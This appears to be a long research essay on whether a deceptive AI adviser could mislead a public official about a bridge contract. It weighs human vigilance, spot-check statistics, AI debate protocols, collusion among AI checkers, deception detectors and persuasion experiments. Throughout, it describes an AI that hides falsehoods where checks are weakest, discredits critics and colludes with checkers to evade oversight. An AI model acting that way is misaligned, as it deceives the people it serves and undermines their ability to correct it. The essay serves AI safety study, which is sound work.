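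Scams, quack medicine and false beliefs about vaccines seem to count against this view. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, put such cases to Mercier as the toughest he could think of. Scams may be weaker evidence against it than they seem, because a fraudster who emails a million people can make a living from the few dozen who reply, even if most people are vigilant. The bridge adviser has only one official to deceive, and she may not be among the few who would be fooled. But an AI that advised thousands of officials would be in the fraudster's position if it did not matter which of them it fooled.

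Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are discriminating and can often protect themselves from deception, but not that deception is therefore rare and unsuccessful. This position is reasonable because a defence that makes conversation worthwhile on average can still fail in particular cases, and one failure may be enough to lead the official to the wrong decision.

### How little campaigns change votes

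The best field evidence for the sceptics comes from American elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier studies of real campaigns and added nine of their own. Most of the earlier studies were experiments in which voters were randomly chosen to receive a letter, a phone call, an advertisement or a visit. The table shows the earlier studies' results as percentage-point changes in support for the campaign's side.

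| When the campaign made contact | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, with effects measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, with effects measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

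The figure in the first row means that contact near a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and even the most optimistic reading of the data gives one in 175. The opposing campaign did not know which voters were in the experiment and could not respond to them alone, so these results can't be explained by the old objection that campaigns only look weak because the two sides cancel each other out.

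Kalla and Broockman's own studies tested face-to-face conversations, which they expected to work better than letters or advertisements. They partnered with Working America, whose door-to-door canvassers raised support for their candidate in the Ohio Senate race by roughly 6 points in late summer 2016. By election day the gain had vanished, and the same conversations held closer to the election had no detectable effect. Across these and earlier studies of phone calls and visits, the average effect in the last two months before an election was 0.58 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

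Kalla and Broockman think party labels and competing messages explain the pattern. By the autumn, voters know each candidate's party and have heard from both sides, so a canvasser has little to add. In primaries and ballot measures, voters have no party label to go by, and campaigns do change some votes. The effects are still modest, since a ballot measure campaign with an effect of 3.23 points wins over about one voter in 31.

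### Attention costs more than argument

AI systems may argue better than canvassers, and in experiments they have sometimes beaten human experts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts this but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, points out that researchers in most such experiments pay people to talk to a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, a persuader first has to get someone's attention, and changing a view the person already holds is harder still.

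He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs about $100 with traditional campaign methods and $48 to $75 with AI chatbots, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though an AI can hold a conversation for almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues also point to the costs of distribution and the difficulty of persuading people.

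Simon's argument is strong when applied to a flood of propaganda. It is much weaker when applied to the bridge adviser, because the official asks the adviser questions every day and has already paid for the answers. His point about changing settled views still applies to her, but only on subjects where she has them.

### Whether one person is predictable

Chance may also limit what intelligence can achieve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human performance at some tasks is already close to the best possible, because so much of the outcome is random. They name forecasting political events as one such task, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at it or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

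Suppose a human adviser who knows an official well can predict, three times out of four, whether she will accept a given claim. Most of the adviser's errors come from things nobody can foresee, such as whether she slept badly or whether an engineer happens to phone. If those things limit anyone's accuracy to 80%, a superintelligent system can beat the adviser by only 5 percentage points. If a plan needs ten independent predictions of this kind to be right, the adviser's chance of success is about 6% and the system's is at most about 11%.

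More data might not help, because the official decides about the bridge only once, in circumstances that won't recur. Kapoor came to these doubts through his doctoral research on how poorly AI predicts social outcomes. A podcast from the Carnegie Endowment describes that research and the serious flaws he and Narayanan found in research on predicting civil war. Simon adds a finding that fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view, from a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain, that tailoring an AI's arguments to each person's attitudes and background made little difference to how well the arguments worked.

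*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply posted on LessWrong, disputes that humans are anywhere near such a limit. Scientists had got stuck at around 40% accuracy in predicting protein shapes until an AI system called AlphaFold reached about 90%, so what looked like a limit on prediction was a limit on human ability. The reply argues that we understand too little to tell how random the world is. It also claims that both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already failing. Language models have overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and trail the best human forecasters by about 20%, and a simple projection has them catching up by mid-2027. In one experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in most debates when it had personal information about the other person.

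The reply is right that nobody has measured the limit, and the conclusion depends heavily on its value. If the limit were 99% in the example above, the system's plan would succeed about 90% of the time. But the reply's evidence doesn't refute the predictions. It shows AI matching the best human forecasters, not clearly beating them, and the debate participants had nothing at stake. The reply also mentions suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. These are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much the chatbots contributed.

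Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a larger gap when applied to deception. The official wants a safe bridge at a fair price, and the bridge adviser gives her false reasons to think that renewing the contract will get her one. The adviser doesn't have to persuade her to act against her interests as she sees them, because she now believes that renewing the contract serves them.

The adviser may not need ten correct predictions either, because it can watch how she reacts to one claim before it chooses the next. The limit matters most when the adviser has to commit early, for example by giving her a false repair date in spring that she will need to remember in autumn.

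Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the premise, because they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, and they would expect the official to have AI help. The reply to this is a comparison with chess, where teams of a human and a computer beat computers alone until around 2013, when the human stopped adding anything. Either way, the help is useful to the official only if it comes from a system other than the adviser deceiving her.

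### What changes when the source is a trusted adviser

Epistemic vigilance relies on signs of trustworthiness, and a mostly truthful adviser shows nearly all of them. The official judges the adviser's competence by its past accuracy, and it is right 98.8% of the time. She judges its goodwill by how it treats her, and it has saved her time and embarrassment for years. She also checks its claims against what she knows, but a false repair date for one joint contradicts nothing she remembers. Much of what she knows about the bridge came from the adviser, so she is partly checking its claims against its own earlier ones.

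She also can't judge the adviser's honesty by its manner. Sperber and colleagues report that people find it hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when the liar is three years old. If the adviser communicates in writing, she has no face or voice to judge.

Checking claims for coherence can even help a deceiver. In another example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara thinks their friend Steve has a new girlfriend, but expects Andy to disagree. She mentions only that Steve has been visiting New York a lot, and Andy draws the conclusion himself. Barbara is being honest, but an adviser could mislead the official in the same way, using facts that the official can confirm.

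The bias towards rejection that Mercier describes gives people some protection at first, but it weakens each time they reject a claim that turns out to be true. The politician who ignored his AI's warning about an infrastructure bill made the kind of mistake Mercier expects, and the mistake made him more willing to believe the AI the next time.

The campaign experiments are even less informative about her. A canvasser is a stranger who openly takes a side and talks to a voter once, while the other side makes its own case. The voter usually has a party, too. The official has no party loyalty that bears on expansion joints, hears from the adviser every day, and may hear from nobody else. Her situation is closer to the ballot measures, where campaigns did have an effect even though, unlike the adviser, they had no record of helping the voter.

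Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigns could sometimes do better by learning which voters were open to persuasion. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign and used the results to choose which doors to knock on. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), their brief on the research, reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition. The estimate comes from comparisons over time, which are weaker evidence than randomised experiments. But an adviser that talks to the official 20 times a day could learn far more about what she tends to believe than a campaign learns about any voter.

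Sceptics answer much of this by arguing that vigilance takes effort, and that people make the effort when a mistake would hurt them, as the experiments with Monishnas and fathers suggest. An official may accept a restaurant recommendation without thinking, but she has reason to check advice about renewing a bridge contract, because a mistake there could end her career. If the adviser saves its lies for the most important decision, which is the best strategy in the formal models, it tells them when she is most careful.

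This argument is strong against a single large lie but weaker against ten small ones, because each can look trivial even when the decision they support is important. The official may question the recommendation closely without wondering about the date of a repair. Still, the adviser needs her to accept all ten. If each independently had a one in ten chance of striking her as odd, there would be about a 65% chance that she noticed at least one. One odd claim would not prove that the adviser was lying, but it might be enough to make her ask someone else about the bridge.

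Other people also have reasons to object to the adviser's advice. The official's deputy may prefer another contractor, the finance department wants to know why the price went up, and the firm that hopes to win the contract has its own engineers. The official can judge their arguments even if she trusts the adviser more than them.

But their objections have to reach her. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community that does not welcome dissenters and whose members seem to have given up their usual vigilance for what the article calls recklessness. An office could become like this if everyone consulted the same adviser and treated disagreement with it as a sign of poor judgment. The politician's AI went further and accused the colleague most likely to contradict it. Such an accusation is less likely to work against a losing bidder, who has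 money at stake and does not work for the official.

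## The case that independent checks would expose the falsehoods

An official who believes everything her adviser tells her can still avoid harm if somebody else finds the lie in time. An engineer can inspect the joint that the contractor supposedly repaired, a clerk can ask the supplier whether it delivered the steel, and another AI system can read all 5,000 of the year's claims overnight. The case for relying on such checks depends only on some of the ten falsehoods conflicting with evidence that the adviser doesn't control.

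Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97. Similarly, an official who can't design a bridge can still read a gauge that measures the width of a crack.

A lie also has to fit the facts connected to it. If the adviser invents a repair in March, the contractor's timesheets, the lane-closure notice and the joint itself all have to match the story. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game in which two players see a photograph and a judge does not. One player truthfully says it shows a cat and points out the cat's green eye. The other claims it shows a dog, and has to explain the green spot as a blade of grass. But if it were grass, there should also be green above or below the spot, and there isn't.

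Independent checks can expose a falsehood only if someone can eventually look at the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. If only the adviser reads the bridge's sensors, a false reading may be just as hard to dispute.

### How many falsehoods a spot check catches

Let N be the number of claims the adviser makes, m the number of placed falsehoods among them, k the number of claims an inspector checks at random, and d the detection rate. Each falsehood has a k/N chance of landing in the sample, and the inspector then recognises it with probability d. The inspector therefore catches it with probability dk/N and misses it with probability 1 − dk/N. To miss all m falsehoods, the inspector has to miss every one, so the chance of catching at least one is about:

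1 − (1 − dk/N)^m

In the bridge example, the adviser places 10 falsehoods among 5,000 claims.

| Detection rate | Chance of catching at least one with 500 random checks | Chance if the inspector checks all 5,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% |

One employee could make 500 checks a year, or two every working day. If a check has a 90% chance of exposing a false claim, those checks have a 61% chance of catching an adviser that tells ten lies that year, but only a 9% chance of catching one that tells a single lie. If a check exposes only one false claim in 20, an adviser that tells ten lies has a 60% chance of getting away with all of them, even if inspectors check everything it says.

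The average detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose checks expose 90% of false claims on most subjects, but only 5% on the hardest tenth. An inspector who estimates the detection rate from the adviser's honest mistakes, which can fall on any subject, will put it at about 82%. But a hostile adviser would place its falsehoods in the hardest tenth, where checks expose only 5% of them.

The inspector can do much better by checking claims that bear on important decisions instead of checking at random. The official already knows which decisions are important, and a falsehood has to bear on one of them to be worth telling. Suppose 40 of the year's claims bear on the bridge contract and 10 of them are false. An inspector who checks 10 of those 40, with a detection rate of 0.9, has a better than 90% chance of catching at least one falsehood. The random inspector makes more checks than that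 in two weeks. This is the best argument for checking, but it depends on the detection rate. At 0.05, the same 10 checks would catch at least one falsehood only 12% of the time.

### What a caught error proves

Honest advisers make mistakes too, so one false claim does not show that an adviser is deceptive. Checkers could measure whether it makes more mistakes than an honest adviser would, but distinguishing an error rate of 1.2% from an honest adviser's 1% takes a very long time.

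Suppose the official wants no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest adviser and an 80% chance of identifying a deceptive one. She would need to check about 16,000 claims, according to the standard formula for comparing an error rate with a known benchmark, and the adviser takes more than three years to make that many. In practice she would need even more, because the calculation assumes that she knows the honest error rate exactly and that her checks find every error.

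Checking only the bridge claims also helps here. An honest adviser would get an average of about 0.4 of the 40 claims wrong, while the deceptive one gets at least 10 wrong. If the inspector checks 10 of them, the chance of finding two or more errors is about 73% with the deceptive adviser and 0.4% with the honest one. The inspector can also look at whom the errors favor. If honest mistakes were as likely to hurt the contractor as to help it, ten mistakes would all help it only about once in 1,000 times.

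These figures are based on the assumption that honest mistakes are independent, which may be wrong. One faulty sensor could produce ten wrong claims about the bridge, all in the contractor's favour. An official who found them would have good reason to delay the contract and investigate, but not yet to conclude that her adviser had lied. She would also need to find them before signing the contract, and an audit at the end of the year might expose the adviser only after she had signed.

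### Debate between AI systems

Some claims are too complicated for the official or her inspector to judge unaided. For these, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a person:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The person reads the debate and decides which system said the most useful true things.
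5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each system tries to win.

The proposal is mainly a way to train AI systems. If honest arguments win debates, a system that practises against copies of itself should learn to be honest, and it could later answer questions without debating each one. But an office could also use debates to examine a recommendation before acting on it.

This case depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One reason to believe it is that the opponent can choose where to attack. Suppose the adviser says that the contractor tightened 900 of the bridge's 1,024 bolts, when it tightened only 850. The opponent asks how many of the 900 are on the north half of the bridge and how many on the south. At least one of the two answers must be false, and the opponent says which. They divide that half the same way. After ten divisions they disagree about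 a single bolt, which someone can test with a wrench. The official learns that the total was false without checking the other 1,023 bolts.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in many board games. If one system presents an answer unopposed, the judge can settle only the problems in NP, a class believed to be much smaller, in which a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

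"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which a judge program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. In that version, the liar had to say in advance which digit it would argue for. When it could change its story during the game, the judge was right only 74.4% of the time. An official should therefore have the adviser put its claims in writing before anyone challenges them.

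### Arguments too long to check

The bolt example works only if the opponent knows which half of the bridge the false number is in. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that finding the error was a serious problem when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano had dealt with several other tactics, such as evasive answers and words whose meaning shifted halfway through. But a dishonest debater could still make what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could find.

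They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without doing a calculation nobody has managed. The dishonest debater can likewise object that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere. The judge hears two similar objections and has no easy way to tell which is justified.

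Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because factoring is famously difficult. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart. They concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to survive a few. Many expert judgments rest on arguments that are neither. An argument that depends on 60 independent steps, each 99% likely to be true, has only a 55% chance of being sound.

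This objection is weaker for the ten falsehoods about the bridge. The adviser invented them and knows where they are, and a rival with the contractor's records can find them one at a time. The objection is more serious if the adviser recommends the contract based on a 30-year forecast of traffic, corrosion and steel prices. A rival system might be sure that the forecast was too optimistic but unable to identify the step that made it so.

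*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. With RSA-2048, the estimator could say that each of the two claims has about a 50% chance of being true. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these numbers is wrong, which it can't do reliably without knowing where the factors are. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator wins and the judge rejects the argument.

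Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the conclusion. The 60-step argument isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 99% to 98% cuts the chance that the whole argument is sound from 55% to 30%.

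The rules that protect the official from obfuscated arguments therefore also reject some correct ones. If the only honest case for renewing the contract is a delicate one, she will have to decide without it. A July 2026 revision reports an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by how that version defined stability. The result also concerns idealised debaters, and it is not yet known whether systems trained under these rules would behave as the theorem predicts.

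### Debates in front of human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, while others dealt with a single copy that argued for either the true or the false statement. Both groups then chose again.

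| What participants had to go on | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three gains from debate are statistically significant, and the small loss with the single adviser is not. The voting results come from combining individual answers afterwards. When participants instead discussed the question in groups after reading the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Confident answers were correct more often. Participants gave 28% of their answers with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and three-quarters of those were correct.

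An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19 found a similar pattern. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

This supports giving the official a second system that argues against the first, since one adviser alone did not help in either experiment. But a judge who is right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, would still approve many bad contracts. The participants were laypeople who read a few hundred words and could not look anything up, so an official with an inspector could do better.

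Access to evidence seems to matter a great deal. Carro and colleagues note that debate worked best in earlier studies when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone. A rival system would therefore be most useful to the official if it could read the inspection reports and show her the relevant page.

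*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI systems argue better for positions they appear to hold, which suggests that honest debaters may have a small advantage. However, the experiment used subjective questions, and a system that planned to deceive someone would have practised arguing for positions it didn't hold.

### AI systems as checkers

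People can't sit through a debate about every claim, so AI systems would have to do much of the checking. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) ran perhaps the closest existing test of whether these systems can find a planted falsehood. They took 1,858 descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one serious flaw in the method. The typical description was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of it. AI models then judged which version was sounder. They saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they were right both times, so guessing would earn credit 25% of the time.

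The best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose correctly in about 78% of the pairs, compared with only 43% for the older Opus 4.6. When models chose wrongly, they often preferred the flawed version because it looked more specific, more open about its methods or closer to standard practice. In one case, a model praised a design for disclosing the information leak that made it unsound.

The test was harder than ordinary checking in one way, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that several models found easy. Expert reviewers also estimated that 14% of the pairs were not valid tests, so a perfect score would mean little. But the test was easier in a more important way, because the models saw both versions and knew that one was worse. The official's checker sees only the adviser's version, which usually has nothing wrong with it.

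Without a second version to compare, AI systems have done much worse. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a test on 91 real errors in 83 published papers. No model tested in 2025 found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of the problems that any model reported were real. At that rate, someone would have to check about 16 reported problems to find each real error.

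Newer models would probably do better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that scientists who assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals sometimes said the AI had caught a problem the human reviewers missed. Even at a 21% detection rate, an AI system that checked all 5,000 of the adviser's claims would have about a 91% chance of catching at least one of the ten falsehoods, if each was as easy to find as an ordinary error. The official would still have to pick it out from the false alarms.

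An AI critic that looks for flaws in another system's answer can also help a weaker AI system judge that answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles with five pairs of models. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and changed little in how many correct answers the judge rejected. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge checked less itself once it had the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

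A critic can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. The weaker model soon began to approve more answers while fewer of them were correct. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each answer, the weaker model stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the true answers were the reward. But the critic had to be limited to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer and the weaker model agreed with it almost every time.

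The official could easily make the same mistake as the judges in Elasky's two unsuccessful pairs. If she treats the critic as one more trusted source, she has only moved her trust from one AI system to another. The critic helps her most when she checks for herself the claims it flags.

### Shared errors and collusion

Several checkers are better than one only if they miss different things. If five checkers each have a 50% chance of noticing a false repair date, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will notice it. If all five are copies of the same model and fail on the same claims, the chance is still 50%.

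AI systems seem to share many of their mistakes. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, AI reviews of scientific papers overlap with one another much more than human reviews do. Carro and colleagues set up panels of AI judges, half of which were instructed to start with a false belief about the topic. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, but using different models helped. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model got slightly worse.

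This seems to be because the judges tended to give in to the majority. In three-judge panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time, although with only three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance. An office that wants several AI systems to check its adviser should therefore use different models and collect their answers before the models can influence each other.

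Checkers might also protect the adviser deliberately. The rules of debate discourage this, because one system can win only if the other loses. But if both systems shared an aim outside the debate, such as keeping people from restricting AI systems, they might do better by letting each other's false claims pass. The experiments above don't show how likely this is, because researchers told the systems what to argue or rewarded them for winning, and the systems had nothing to gain by cooperating.

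An office can look for signs of collusion by putting the same known errors into the adviser's reports and into reports by other people, then seeing whether the checker finds them equally often. If the checker misses far more of them in the adviser's reports, it is either protecting the adviser or trusting it too much, and the office should replace it either way. This test could fail if the checker recognised which errors the office had planted. The official can also send someone to look at the bridge, a check that involves no AI system.

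### Getting the adviser to report what it knows

Outside checks work poorly when the adviser has information that nobody else has. It would be better if the adviser reported what it knew. Training an AI system to do this is a problem researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge". "Knowledge" here means the information the system uses to make its predictions, whether or not it puts that information into words.

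However, people can reward only answers that seem right to them. Suppose a developer trains the adviser on 1,000 questions about bridges, and a human engineer judges each answer from photographs. In 980 cases the photographs give the right impression, but in the other 20 they don't show a crack that the adviser's sensors detect. The engineer approves 980 answers if the adviser always reports what the sensors show, but all 1,000 if it always reports what the engineer would conclude from the photographs. Training therefore favours the second habit, even though nobody intended to teach the adviser to mislead.

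Barnes and Christiano warn that almost any system of rewards used in training is likely to favour answers that sound plausible to the people giving the rewards. They consider getting an AI system to report everything it knows a key step for safety, because a supervisor who knew all the consequences of a dangerous plan could reject it.

More careful judging helps, but only up to a point. If the developer sends someone to inspect the 20 hidden cracks, the adviser will lose approval for describing what the photographs suggest. It might then learn to report the truth, or it might learn to report whatever a person would conclude after a physical inspection. As with the official's good track record, checking wouldn't distinguish the two habits, because they would give different answers only to questions that even an inspection couldn't settle.

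### Why deception detectors are hard to test

Another approach is to look for signs of deception inside the AI. A language model's answers come from the activity of many artificial neurons, which researchers can record. If lying produced a recognisable pattern in their activity, a detector could flag a false claim that nobody could check independently.

Even an imperfect detector would be valuable. Suppose it flags 99% of the adviser's lies and wrongly flags 1% of its other claims. Over a year, it would flag about 10 lies and 50 other claims. The official could not act on a flag alone, since five out of six would be false alarms, but her inspector would have only 60 claims to investigate instead of 5,000.

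Nobody can currently say whether a detector is that good. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. They find that the field lacks such examples, for three reasons.

Some deception is more like a reflex than a strategy. Unlike a poker player who bluffs, an opossum that plays dead probably doesn't think about what others will believe. It is hard to tell which an AI system resembles. In one experiment, developers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons or just have acquired a habit. A detector that recognises one kind of deception might miss the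 other.

Models may also treat a test as fiction. In one widely used test, a model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether the documents are safe after a possible break-in. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described itself snapping to attention, its eyes locked on the president's. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone, any more than a novelist is. When they asked the same model who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

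Instructions can change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it insisted that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. This may be closer to an honest mistake, though a researcher might label it a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find each useful but incomplete. Researchers could look for any statement that a model believes to be false, not only for strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could also use the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, in which the models sometimes state an intention to deceive. But then they would count a model as honest whenever it deceived without writing down its intention, which is when a detector would be most useful.

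A developer who reports a 99% success rate for a detector has probably measured it on reflexes, role-play or openly stated lies. The detector may still work on an adviser that is deceiving the official on purpose, but she can't assume that the 99% figure applies.

### What would settle the dispute

The dispute over independent checks is mainly about how often they would catch falsehoods that a very capable adviser chose because they are hard to check. The experiments so far have not measured this, because their false claims came from researchers, from lists of known errors, or from models that researchers had told to argue for a given answer.

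A better experiment would use realistic decision files, such as the records behind an old bridge contract. One AI system would place a few falsehoods where it expected checkers to miss them. People and other AI systems would then check the files with the same access a real office would have, including permission to call the contractor or visit the site. They would also check files containing only honest mistakes, so that the researchers could count false accusations.

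The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with stronger advisers and see whether the detection rate fell. Elasky and colleagues cite two relevant results. In one, larger models gave answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. The other compared several methods of supervision in games such as debate, and all of them succeeded less often as the gap in capability between the supervised system and its supervisor grew. It therefore matters whether the official's checkers improve as quickly as her adviser does.

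If the detection rate stayed near 50% even for the adviser's most carefully chosen claims, an office that checked its whole bridge file would almost certainly find at least one of the ten falsehoods. If the rate fell to 5%, the office would usually find none, and the official would be safer basing large decisions only on claims that someone could verify without the adviser's help.

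## Whether more capable systems persuade better

Independent checks, even with a high detection rate, would do little to protect the official if the adviser could talk her out of sending an inspector or explain away the inspector's report. So it matters whether AI systems become more persuasive as they become more capable. Well over 100,000 people have taken part in experiments on AI persuasion, but most of the experiments were about political opinions.

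### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

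Most of the human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research before they started.

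The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group, in percentage points, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

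On these figures, someone who rated a proposal at 40 would rate it at about 48 after talking to an elite debater and 53 after talking to the AI. Among people who opposed the proposal at first, 48% of those who talked to the AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The best individual human persuader in the first two experiments, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI.

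The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their average effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it, based on a slightly different analysis from the one used for the 4.6 in the table.

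The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it wait as long as a debater would and keep its messages about as short. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The difference between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

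### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to argue with facts and evidence, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation on average. The constrained version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they shifted people's views. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

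Whether the claims were true seemed to matter little. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the number of all claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a partner was giving them false information. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

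This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't show that only volume matters. The constraint made the AI's messages shorter, slower and less dense with facts, so the experiment can't completely separate these effects. The debaters were also more persuasive per claim. Coaching raised their number of claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6, and with that many they did as well as an AI that made 12.

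*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found less support for a link between facts and persuasion. The researchers tested seven models on 19,145 people and told each model to rely on information in a random share of its conversations. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations that relied heavily on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Chen's team scored how prominent the evidence was from 1 to 5, whereas Hackenburg's team counted claims, which may explain part of the disagreement. If the instruction holds some GPT models back, the expert study may have underestimated how persuasive those models can be.

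### Actions and fading effects

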